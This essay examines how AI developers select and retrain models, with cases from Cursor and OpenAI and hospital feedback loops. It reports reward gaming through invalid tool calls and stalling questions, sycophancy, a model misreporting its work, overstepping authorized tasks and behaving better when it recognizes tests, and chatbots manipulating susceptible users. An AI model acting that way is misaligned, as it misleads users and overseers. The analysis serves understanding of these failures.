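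By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the new version. In a comparison run on users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post gives no margins of error for these small changes, and both measures are probably close to the signals used in training.

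The training also rewarded some unwanted behavior. Composer works by issuing tool calls, such as a command to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a valid attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

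Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. The company noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. A reward of zero for doing nothing was central to Tab's design, but much the same feature became a loophole in Composer, because a user who asks for a code change wants it made.

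Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people who are trying to get something done will complain. That seems right for broken tool calls, but it is less reassuring about faults that users enjoy or don't notice, such as a security hole in code that runs.

### What choosing the best of 20 does

Suppose developers train 20 candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's true usefulness plus something unrelated:

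*S* = *U* + *E*

Both parts follow a bell curve and vary equally. They are measured from the average candidate, in standard deviations of usefulness. Because the parts are unrelated, their variances add, giving the score a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 1.87 × 1.41, or about 2.64. The two parts contribute equally, so on average only half of that, 1.32, is usefulness.

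If *E* is noise, such as luck with the test questions, the winner will score only about 1.32 on a fresh test. The developers may be disappointed, but the model is still better than the average candidate.

But suppose *E* is agreeableness, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and the score comes from users' ratings. Agreeableness is a property of the model, so the winner will score 2.6 again with a new group of similar users. Selection has raised usefulness and agreeableness by 1.32 each. If the developers train 20 variants of the winner, with the same spread as before, and do this for five rounds, each trait rises by about 6.6. Luck doesn't build up like this, because luck in one test doesn't carry over to the next.

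Fresh test sets therefore correct for luck but leave agreeableness alone. To limit agreeableness, developers need a measure that doesn't reward it, or people who can recognize it and reject a candidate. The same arithmetic gives the average result of several ways of choosing among the 20:

| How the developers choose | Usefulness of the winner | Agreeableness of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest user rating | 1.32 | 1.32 |
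| Highest average rating from two groups of similar users | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Highest average of a user rating and a separate test of usefulness | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| Expert testers reject the more agreeable half, then highest user rating | about 1.4 | about −0.4 |
| A perfect measure of usefulness | 1.87 | 0 |

The separate test in the third row is as inaccurate as the user rating, but its errors are unrelated to agreeableness. A second measure helps only if its errors differ from those of the first, so adding a second group of similar users doesn't help.

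Surprisingly, the veto removes half the candidates without making the winner any less useful, because the models left to rate differ less in agreeableness. But this is the best case, since it assumes that the testers always judge agreeableness correctly.

### From candidate to release

A candidate model normally goes through several checks before everyone gets it. The first are offline tests, which run the model on stored cases, so developers can easily repeat them on every version. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company retests new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) that testers had found earlier. Offline tests cover only what somebody thought to include. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that an agent's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task matter to users, but existing benchmarks don't capture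 them well.

Expert trials partly fill this gap. People who know how the model should behave use it freely for hours and report what seems wrong, including problems that no test measures.

In a silent run, the new model works on live cases beside the old one, but users see only the old model's output. A hospital could run a new version of its ward program this way for a month. If the two versions disagree about 40 of 1,000 patients, the developers need to examine only those 40 to find out which version is more accurate. But a silent run can't show how nurses would respond to the new alarms. It is also hard to do with a chatbot, because what a user writes next depends on the last reply. Simulation is a partial substitute. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of deployment, built on the company's internal use of its coding agent Codex, to forecast misbehavior.

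The company next runs an A/B test, in which it randomly gives some users the new version and compares them with users who still have the old one. These tests can measure small changes in common behavior if they are large enough. For example, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfied users from 50% to 51% requires about 40,000 people in each group. A/B tests are poor at finding rare harms. If an update gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such case.

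Since some faults will get through, developers also need a rollback, a quick way to return everyone to the old version. Frequent releases make it harder to know which old version to return to. A team that compares each version only with the one before it, and tolerates a 0.5% loss each time, could lose 39% over 100 releases without failing a check. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

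### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update had gone through most of these checks, but OpenAI still had to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

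OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This resembles the example of the candid and flattering answers, where giving ratings more weight reverses the result. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

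| Check before release | Result, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, including those of behavior |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | The users who tried it seemed to like it |
| Test for flattery | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

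The A/B test was weak evidence because, like the training, it relied partly on whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would also do well in the test. This is the case in the second row of the selection table, where two measures go wrong in the same way. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on pleasing the user.

Their warning was vague, though. Some had worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing had explicitly flagged flattery, a risk OpenAI had discussed for some time. The account also doesn't include how many earlier updates had felt wrong to some testers but turned out fine, so it is hard to tell how often a veto would have blocked a good model.

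OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on trials, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance, so users had to discover the change themselves.

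### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. The company had planned to release it in October as an agent for long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it was authorized to do without checking back.

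Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles, such as a missing permission, are there for a reason. If developers select only for finished tasks, they may also get an agent that works around those obstacles. Better measurement won't settle how many unauthorized actions to accept in exchange for a more persistent agent, because that is a judgment about values.

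The decision is consistent with the promises of 2025, but OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time and might have decided differently without it. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due the week of the decision.

OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and put it through more reinforcement learning. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the result. By then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had paused training its most capable models and then resumed it with their internet access cut off.

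GPT-6.2 seems to have some of the same problems as its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report, according to which GPT-6.2 matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. An agent that says a task is done without mentioning a test it couldn't run has misled its user, though less seriously than one that invents a result. OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to be at least as good as the old one in every respect.

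The same report finds that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing when it is in a test, which makes every offline comparison harder to interpret. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 5% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognize, but in only 1% of tests it does recognize. If it recognizes 80% of tests, its measured rate is 1.8%. A successor that recognizes 95% of them would score 1.2%, and so look a third better, even though it behaves the same in real tasks. Developers who select on that score may be selecting for the ability to recognize tests.

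### Are developers like breeders?

Keeping the best variants and building on them resembles breeding, which has led to a dispute about what kind of AI the process will produce. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolutionary forces will influence which systems succeed and get copied, even though humans oversee their development. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants leave more copies than others, and that the copies inherit their traits, and AI models meet all three conditions. Companies and armed forces compete to build the most successful systems, and Hendrycks expects this competition to favor selfish ones, as it usually does among animals.

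Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI meets these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They think the result depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs also evolved by selection, but breeders decided which dogs had puppies and removed those that attacked people, so most breeds are friendly. Humans likewise decide which AI models to develop and release. In an article for Human Progress, Boudry says the selection comes from designers, programmers, consumers and regulators, who mostly want cooperative systems. He and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be dangerous.

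The company cases support Boudry and Friederich on control. OpenAI withdrew one model and refused to release another because of how they behaved, much as a breeder would. Competition didn't prevent this, even though the refusal came on the day its rival Anthropic launched a new model. Hendrycks can fairly reply that the delay lasted less than two months, and that the model OpenAI then released was worse on one measure of honesty than the one already on sale.

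Neither account quite predicts the faults that appeared. GPT-4o's flattery was neither selfish nor what its makers wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closest. It agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection for usefulness won't produce a drive to dominate, but expects it to make AI submissive and sycophantic, which can reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. GPT-6.1's overstepping seems to fit a different argument, that a system may acquire troublesome habits because they help it reach almost any goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses this argument, which Boudry finds weak. An agent can ignore a missing permission to finish its task without having any instinct for self-preservation.

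Developers can select only on what their tests and users reveal. Darwin noted the same limit in breeding, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, and reply that it would have to be selfish already to do so. That answers the objection about deliberate hiding, but a trait can also escape selection because users enjoy it or because it seldom shows up in tests.

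Boudry and Friederich's argument also depends on people remaining in charge of how new models are produced. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes. If such models start choosing the training data and the winning candidates for their successors, people will no longer be fully in charge. Boudry and Friederich say that selection by an intelligent AI would still be planned rather than blind, and so needn't favor selfishness. But the planning would serve users only to the extent that the AI's own training had given it the right criteria.

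## What goes wrong when a system learns from decisions it has influenced?

GPT-4o became overly flattering partly because its responses could influence the ratings that OpenAI trained it on. Hospital records can be skewed in the same way when doctors act on a model's warnings and developers later retrain the model on the results. The warnings can seem wrong in those records because they helped prevent harm, or right because they helped cause it.

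### A ward that retrains its alarm

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients on a ward would deteriorate under the usual care. The ward's model flags 180 of the 1,000, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat the flagged patients early, which keeps 60 of those 80 from deteriorating.

| Patients who deteriorate | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 180 flagged | 80 (44%) | 20 (11%) |
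| Among the other 820 | 20 (2.4%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The alarm sounds when the estimated risk is above 20%. For simplicity, suppose the model gives all 180 patients the same risk. After a year, the developers retrain it on the new records, in which 11% of these patients deteriorated. The records don't show that treatment kept the figure down, so the new model puts similar patients below the threshold. The alarms stop, so the early treatment does too, and 100 patients on the ward deteriorate the next year. Those records show a risk of 44% again, so the following model restores the alarm. The ward alternates between 40 and 100 events a year, an average of 70, whereas without retraining it would have had 40 every year.

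Adding each year's records to the old ones, instead of replacing them, only delays the problem. The estimated risk falls from 44% to 28%, 22% and then 19%, so the alarm disappears in the fourth year. Bad outcomes that year then raise the estimate to 24% and bring the alarm back.

Ordinary monitoring would encourage the mistake. The model flags 80% of the patients who need help, but treatment prevents many of their events. The records therefore contain only 40 events, 20 of them in flagged patients, and the model's sensitivity seems to have dropped to 50%. A hospital that retrains whenever measured performance falls would retrain this model, even though the apparent drop came from successful treatment of the patients it flagged.

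### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Ordinary training minimizes the average penalty *L* over cases from a fixed distribution *D*, which describes what cases occur and how often. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the parameters *w* of the model in use, so it becomes *D*(*w*). The quantity that matters is then

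average penalty in use = average of *L*(*z*, *w*) over cases *z* from *D*(*w*)

Each case *z* consists of a person's measurements and outcome. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases.

The best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, has the lowest average penalty in use. Retraining instead finds the parameters that best fit the cases the current model produced, treating those cases as fixed. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

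Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics applies to a bank that charges more interest when its model predicts a default, which makes default more likely. Suppose 70% of riskier applicants and 30% of safer ones would default if the predictions had no influence. Each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual default rate 0.2 points in the same direction.

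The first model predicts 70% for the riskier group, and 74% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and soon settles at 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. If *m* is the original departure from 50% (20 points) and *e* is the strength of the influence (0.2), the stable model departs from 50% by *m*/(1 − *e*) and the best model by *m*/(1 − 2*e*):

| | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults | Average squared error |
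|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Best model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The model with the lowest error exaggerates its predictions, because doing so pushes outcomes closer to certainty and makes them easier to predict. This model is best only for the bank's forecasts, since it causes more of the riskier applicants to default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

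*ε* × *β* / *γ* < 1

Here *ε* measures how far the distribution moves when the parameters change, *β* how quickly the slope of the penalty can change, and *γ* how sharply the penalty curves upward around its minimum. Retraining moves the parameters less when the penalty is sharply curved and more when the distribution is sensitive to them. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most the number on the left, so if that number is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

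With the ward's alarm, retraining never settles. Estimates of 19% and 21% lead to completely different care, so a tiny change in the model can greatly change the records used to retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

A hospital could make the model's risk estimates settle over repeated retraining by replacing the alarm with graded care. Suppose staff treat all 180 patients early when the estimated risk is 44%, a quarter of them when it is 11%, and proportionate numbers in between. With each retraining, the estimate moves from 44% to 11%, 36%, 17%, 31% and so on, until it settles at about 25%. The stable model correctly predicts the share of these patients who will deteriorate, so it passes every test of calibration.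 But 46 patients now deteriorate, compared with 20 when staff treated everyone in the group early.

Penalizing each recorded deterioration during training wouldn't help. Retraining treats the recorded events as fixed, so the penalty would be the same for every candidate and couldn't change which one is chosen.

The loss from settling for a stable model depends on how strongly predictions influence outcomes. Under suitable assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues show that the gap between the stable and best parameters is at most proportional to *ε*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes the stable model as a good approximation under certain assumptions. In general, though, the stable model can be far from the best. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point this out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* and develop ways to search for the best model directly.

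### Where a loop can close

Not every feedback loop works by changing outcomes. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five kinds by what the decision changes:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system next | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Some groups are missing from the data |
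| Individual | The people themselves | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | The data correctly record an unfair situation |
| Feature | What the system measures about people | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurements misrepresent some people |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Some groups are missing from the data |
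| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower default | Recorded outcomes misrepresent some people |

The ward has an outcome loop, and recording treatments more carefully would help there. It would not help the lender, who has no outcomes for rejected applicants. To get them, the lender would have to grant some loans that the model advises against.

Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behavior to get a better decision. A student who learns more to meet a college's admission rule changes what the college wants to predict, while one who only practices for the entrance test changes just the measurement.

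Feedback loops can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but its recommendations produced accurate new data about what people clicked on, and the bias disappeared. In another version, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89.

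### When false alarms come true

The ward's model did good that didn't show in the records. Records can also hide harm. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) discusses a case in which a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient is dying. Doctors switch to palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of recovery, and the patient dies. The prediction then appears correct in the records.

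Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. In the worst case, all 260 flagged patients die. Only 31% of the warnings were right to begin with, but all of them look correct in the records. Sensitivity seems to rise from 80% to 93%, because the records contain 280 deaths and the model flagged 260 of those patients. A successor trained on these records will learn to repeat the errors.

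The same group simulated this process in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). They used about 31,000 intensive-care records to build models that predicted death within 48 hours. They trained each model on the earliest years, then updated it every year and tested it on the next year's patients. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the label to "died" before the next update. Adam and colleagues deliberately assumed that no doctor ever questioned the model.

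The models' ability to predict the true outcomes declined over the years, and the rate depended on several choices:

- **Alarm threshold.** Developers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score at release. Here that meant false alarms for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold with 9% had a slightly lower initial score but gave better predictions on average after 2002.
- **Size of the model.** With false alarms for 20% of survivors, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The larger network could fit the false labels more closely.
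- **Old data.** When developers kept all the earlier records, updating more often did no detectable extra damage. When they discarded old records, frequent updates were significantly worse, because false labels soon made up more of the training data.

Human checking also helped more than expected. Adam and colleagues simulated two models. Checking stopped half of the first model's false alarms from becoming false labels. The second, stricter model made half as many false alarms, but all of them became false labels. Both models started with about the same number of false labels, but the first deteriorated less. This supports keeping a doctor in charge, although the simulation overturned errors at random, and real doctors are probably less likely to catch errors that look plausible.

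A silent run before release can't reveal this kind of deterioration, because the new model doesn't yet influence anyone's decisions.

### Retraining in simulated and real hospitals

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the ward's problem, in which successful treatment changes the records, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The main variable was the effective intervention rate, the share of correctly flagged patients for whom staff act on the warning and prevent the event. In the ward example, this rate is 60/80, or 75%, the highest they simulated.

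They tested three situations, setting the alarm thresholds to catch 90% of events:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital retrains a model that predicts death | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| A hospital builds a model that predicts death after using one for kidney injury | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

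The second situation arises because preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a later death. The records then show that a patient with dangerous measurements survived, but the new model's own history does not explain why. In the third, staff act on one model's prediction and change the patient's condition, which makes the other model's prediction out of date. A hospital could therefore make a model less accurate without retraining it.

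An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives more detail but had not been peer reviewed. When staff prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. Performance roughly leveled off at this worse standard after two or three retrainings, in line with the theory that a model can settle.

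Prevented deaths may not explain all of that loss. The simulation also assumed neglect, in which 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called safe died because staff paid them less attention. Because these patients had seemed healthy, a retrained model has to flag many more patients like them to keep catching 90% of recorded deaths. Over all the retrainings, average specificity was 0.60 with no influence on care, 0.48 when staff prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. If prevented deaths were the main cause, one would expect specificity to fall more between 5% and 50% than between 0% and 5%, but it fell less. Neglect may explain much of the first fall, since its assumed rate didn't depend on how many deaths staff prevented.

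The most realistic estimate so far comes from CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. For a 2025 conference poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians in real time and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers used these findings to choose settings for a simulation of retraining, and the setting closest to CHARTwatch had an effective intervention rate of 10%.

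One study estimated that each retraining would lower AUC by less than 2%, and that these losses added up over successive retrainings. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who doesn't. The losses were much smaller than those in the published simulations, but the estimate relies on 100 alerts at one hospital and on judgments about which events staff prevented.

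If the ward in the example prevented only 10% of its 80 events, or 8 events, the recorded risk among flagged patients would fall from 44% to 40%, and the retrained model would still flag them. So retraining is most dangerous when using the model prevents many of the events it predicts, or when patients' estimated risk is already close to the threshold.

Never retraining a model is also risky. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the first wave of COVID-19 changed sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily turned them off. Vaid and colleagues found that no updating method worked in all their simulations. They advise developers to simulate planned updates for each hospital before using them there.

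### Loops that run through people

In the hospital simulations, the model changes the records but the people keep making decisions the same way. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, study a broader process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They focus on recommender systems, which they think influence behavior far more widely than specialized tools such as diagnostic aids. A user's choices become training data, the retrained system makes new suggestions, and those suggestions affect the user's next choices.

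*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should explicitly model how each user changes. Performative prediction describes how a population's data change in response to a model, but not what happens to one person over time. In the paper's example, the attention span of a video site's user halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video shown. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span.

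If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the site then cuts quality to 0.5, watch time first drops to 1 and then keeps falling toward 0.5 as attention declines. A short A/B test would measure only part of this loss, because it would end before attention had finished declining.

A chatbot can similarly gain from influencing its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Developers would see no sign of a problem in ratings from the other 98%. The study shows that a chatbot can earn a good average rating while seriously harming a few users,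 but because its users were simulated, it can't show how often real people would reward manipulation.

The effect on users can also outlast the conversation. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) trained a network on people's slightly biased judgments of faces. The network exaggerated the bias, and people who worked with it became more biased. The increase was larger than when people interacted with other people.

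Training can exaggerate a bias. Suppose 53 of 100 radiologists would call a certain kind of unclear scan abnormal, and 47 would call it normal. A model that has to give one answer will make the fewest errors on their labels by calling every such scan abnormal, which turns a difference of six radiologists into a fixed rule. If radiologists who see the model's answers every day start to agree with them, perhaps 60 of 100 will label the next unclear scan abnormal, and the new labels will seem to confirm the model.

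When a system influences people's decisions, their judgment becomes a less reliable check on it. A doctor who has worked with a biased model for a year may carry its bias into cases where the model is switched off. To detect this, a hospital would need to compare the doctor's unaided decisions from before and after that year.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to leave doubtful cases out of the training data. Its effect depends on which cases developers remove, as the ward's first retraining shows:

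| Training data | Estimated risk of the flagged group (true value 44%) |
|---|---|
| New records only | 11% |
| Old and new records | 28% |
| Old and new records, without newly flagged patients who stayed well | 50% |
| Old and new records, without any newly flagged patients | 44% |

Colacci and colleagues tested the rule in the third row and found that it may help. In the ward example it overshoots, because it also removes patients who would have stayed well anyway. The rule in the fourth row gives the right answer, but only because it relies entirely on old records for high-risk patients. If those patients change, or a new drug lowers their risk, the model can't learn about the change. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, this rule worked best on the intensive-care data. Vaid and colleagues found that such removals only partly restored performance. They also leave fewer examples of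 the rare events the model needs to learn about.

Developers could try to remove only the false labels, but these are hard to find. Adam and colleagues tested three methods that search for suspicious labels. None did well on labels that the model itself had corrupted, and on one data set all three did no better than chance.

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which predictions staff act on. For each alarm, the hospital would need to record the score, the time, who saw the alarm, and what treatment followed. This takes staff time and better software, and they think hospitals would have to stop using their models until the software exists. Retraining can still go wrong with such a record. When the researchers gave models an extra input showing that staff had acted on an earlier prediction, the retrained models relied too heavily on that input and did worse on new patients.

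Pedreschi and colleagues want similar records from online platforms, covering what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the platform retrained the system on those reactions. Researchers usually have data only on people's choices, so they can't tell how much the system influenced those choices.

**Causal adjustment for treatment.** Once a hospital has these records, it can estimate what would have happened without treatment. Suppose staff act on only 120 of the 180 alarms, and the flagged patients fall into two groups:

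| | Sicker patients | Milder patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Treated early | 75 | 45 |
| Not treated early | 15 | 45 |
| Events among those not treated early | 10 | 10 |

Among patients who didn't get early treatment, 20 of 60 deteriorated, or 33%. This is too low, because staff treated most of the sicker patients. The adjustment gives each of the 15 sicker untreated patients a weight of six, because they represent all 90 patients in their group, and each of the 45 milder ones a weight of two. This gives the correct estimate, (10 × 6 + 10 × 2)/180, or 44%.

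The method works only if the records contain whatever led staff to treat one patient and not another. If a nurse acted because a patient looked gray, and nobody recorded that, the estimate will be wrong. The method also fails if staff treat every patient in a group, because no untreated patients are left to represent the rest. The weights become large and unstable well before that point. Adam and colleagues considered some proposals of this kind impractical because developers would have to model the treatments as well as the disease.

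**Labels from independent experts.** Experts can diagnose a case without relying on the model. Early treatment doesn't change whether last week's scan showed a tumor, so Vaid and colleagues consider the labels of diagnostic models immune to this kind of corruption. But experts can only estimate what would have happened to a treated patient on the ward without treatment, and having seen the model's score may bias their estimate.

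Adam and colleagues suggest recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after a model's prediction appears, for a random sample of patients. Developers can then measure how much the model changes opinions and leave out cases where its prediction seems unreliable. Using a sample keeps the interruptions manageable but gives less data. The choice of expert also matters, because clinicians may have absorbed the model's bias. How a hospital should organize this labeling is a separate problem.

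The most direct remedy is to choose some patients at random and withhold the model's alarms about them from staff. These patients' records show what happens under the usual care, and nobody has to guess why staff treated one patient and not another.

In medicine, withholding alarms harms patients, and the harm is easy to calculate. If the ward withholds 10% of its alarms, 18 flagged patients a year go without early treatment. Eight of them will deteriorate, and treatment would have prevented six of those events. In return, the hospital gets an estimate that 44% of flagged patients deteriorate without early treatment, with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would require withholding about 95 alarms, which would lead to about 32 preventable events.

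A randomized trial is easier to defend before anyone knows whether the alarms help. Afterward, the hospital would be withholding care it has good reason to think works, and the patients put at risk would gain little from the improved model. The hospital could withhold alarms only from patients just above the threshold, who are at lower risk, but it would learn nothing about those at highest risk. It could introduce the model on different wards at different times, but it would have a comparison group only until the last ward received the model.

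Never withholding the alarm can also harm patients, since a retraining error leads to 60 more events on the example ward in one year. But the ward can avoid that error without a comparison group, by keeping the old model or leaving flagged patients out of the new data. So cleaner training data alone seems a weak reason to withhold a warning that works. The case for withholding alarms is stronger when treatments or patients have changed so much that the hospital no longer knows whether they help.

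## Why can a more accurate update make a team worse?

Retraining can hurt a team even when the records are clean and the new model is more accurate. People who work with a model learn where it errs, and an update can change where it errs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. In their example, a doctor uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may act on them.

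### One hundred cases before and after an update

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The user knows exactly which 80, accepts the model's advice on those, and decides the other 20 alone with 70% accuracy. The team gets 80 + 14 = 94 right.

The new model is right on 88 cases, but it is wrong on 8 of the old 80. Its compatibility, the share of the old model's right answers that it keeps, is therefore 72/80, or 0.90. It also gets 16 of the other 20 right, but this helps only if the user starts listening to it there:

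| What the user does after the update | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old habits | 72 + 14 = 86 |
| Accepts all the advice | 88 |
| Learns to spot the 8 new failures, but still decides the old 20 alone | 72 + 5.6 + 14 = 91.6 |
| Also learns which 16 of the old 20 the model now gets right | 88 + 8.4 = 96.4 |

After full relearning, the team makes 2.4 more right decisions per 100 cases than it did before the update. Until then, it makes 8 fewer per 100. If the user relearned everything at once after 300 cases, the team would have lost 24 right decisions and would need another 1,000 cases to make up for them.

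The size of the loss depends on two strong assumptions, that the user had a perfect mental model of the old system and that they never check the advice on cases where it used to be reliable. If the user corrected half of the 8 new errors, the team would get 90. A user who knew nothing about the old model and accepted all the advice would go from 80 to 88, so the update most harms the users who knew the old model best. Few users know a model that well. The physicians who used CORA, for instance, corrected only about a third of its errors. Real losses are therefore probably smaller than in the example.

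If the new model's 88 right answers had included all 80 of the old model's, the team would have stayed at 94 with its old habits and could still have reached 96.4.

### A training loss that penalizes new errors

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expected compatibility score would equal the new model's accuracy, which is 0.88 in this example. The actual score of 0.90 is only slightly higher, so the new model is barely more accurate on the cases the old model got right than it is overall.

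For a particular user, the only new errors that matter are those in cases where the user trusted the old model. Developers with thousands of users rarely know whom each of them trusts on what, so Bansal and colleagues try to protect all of the old model's right answers. They add a term to the usual penalty:

*L*c = *L* + *λ* × *D*

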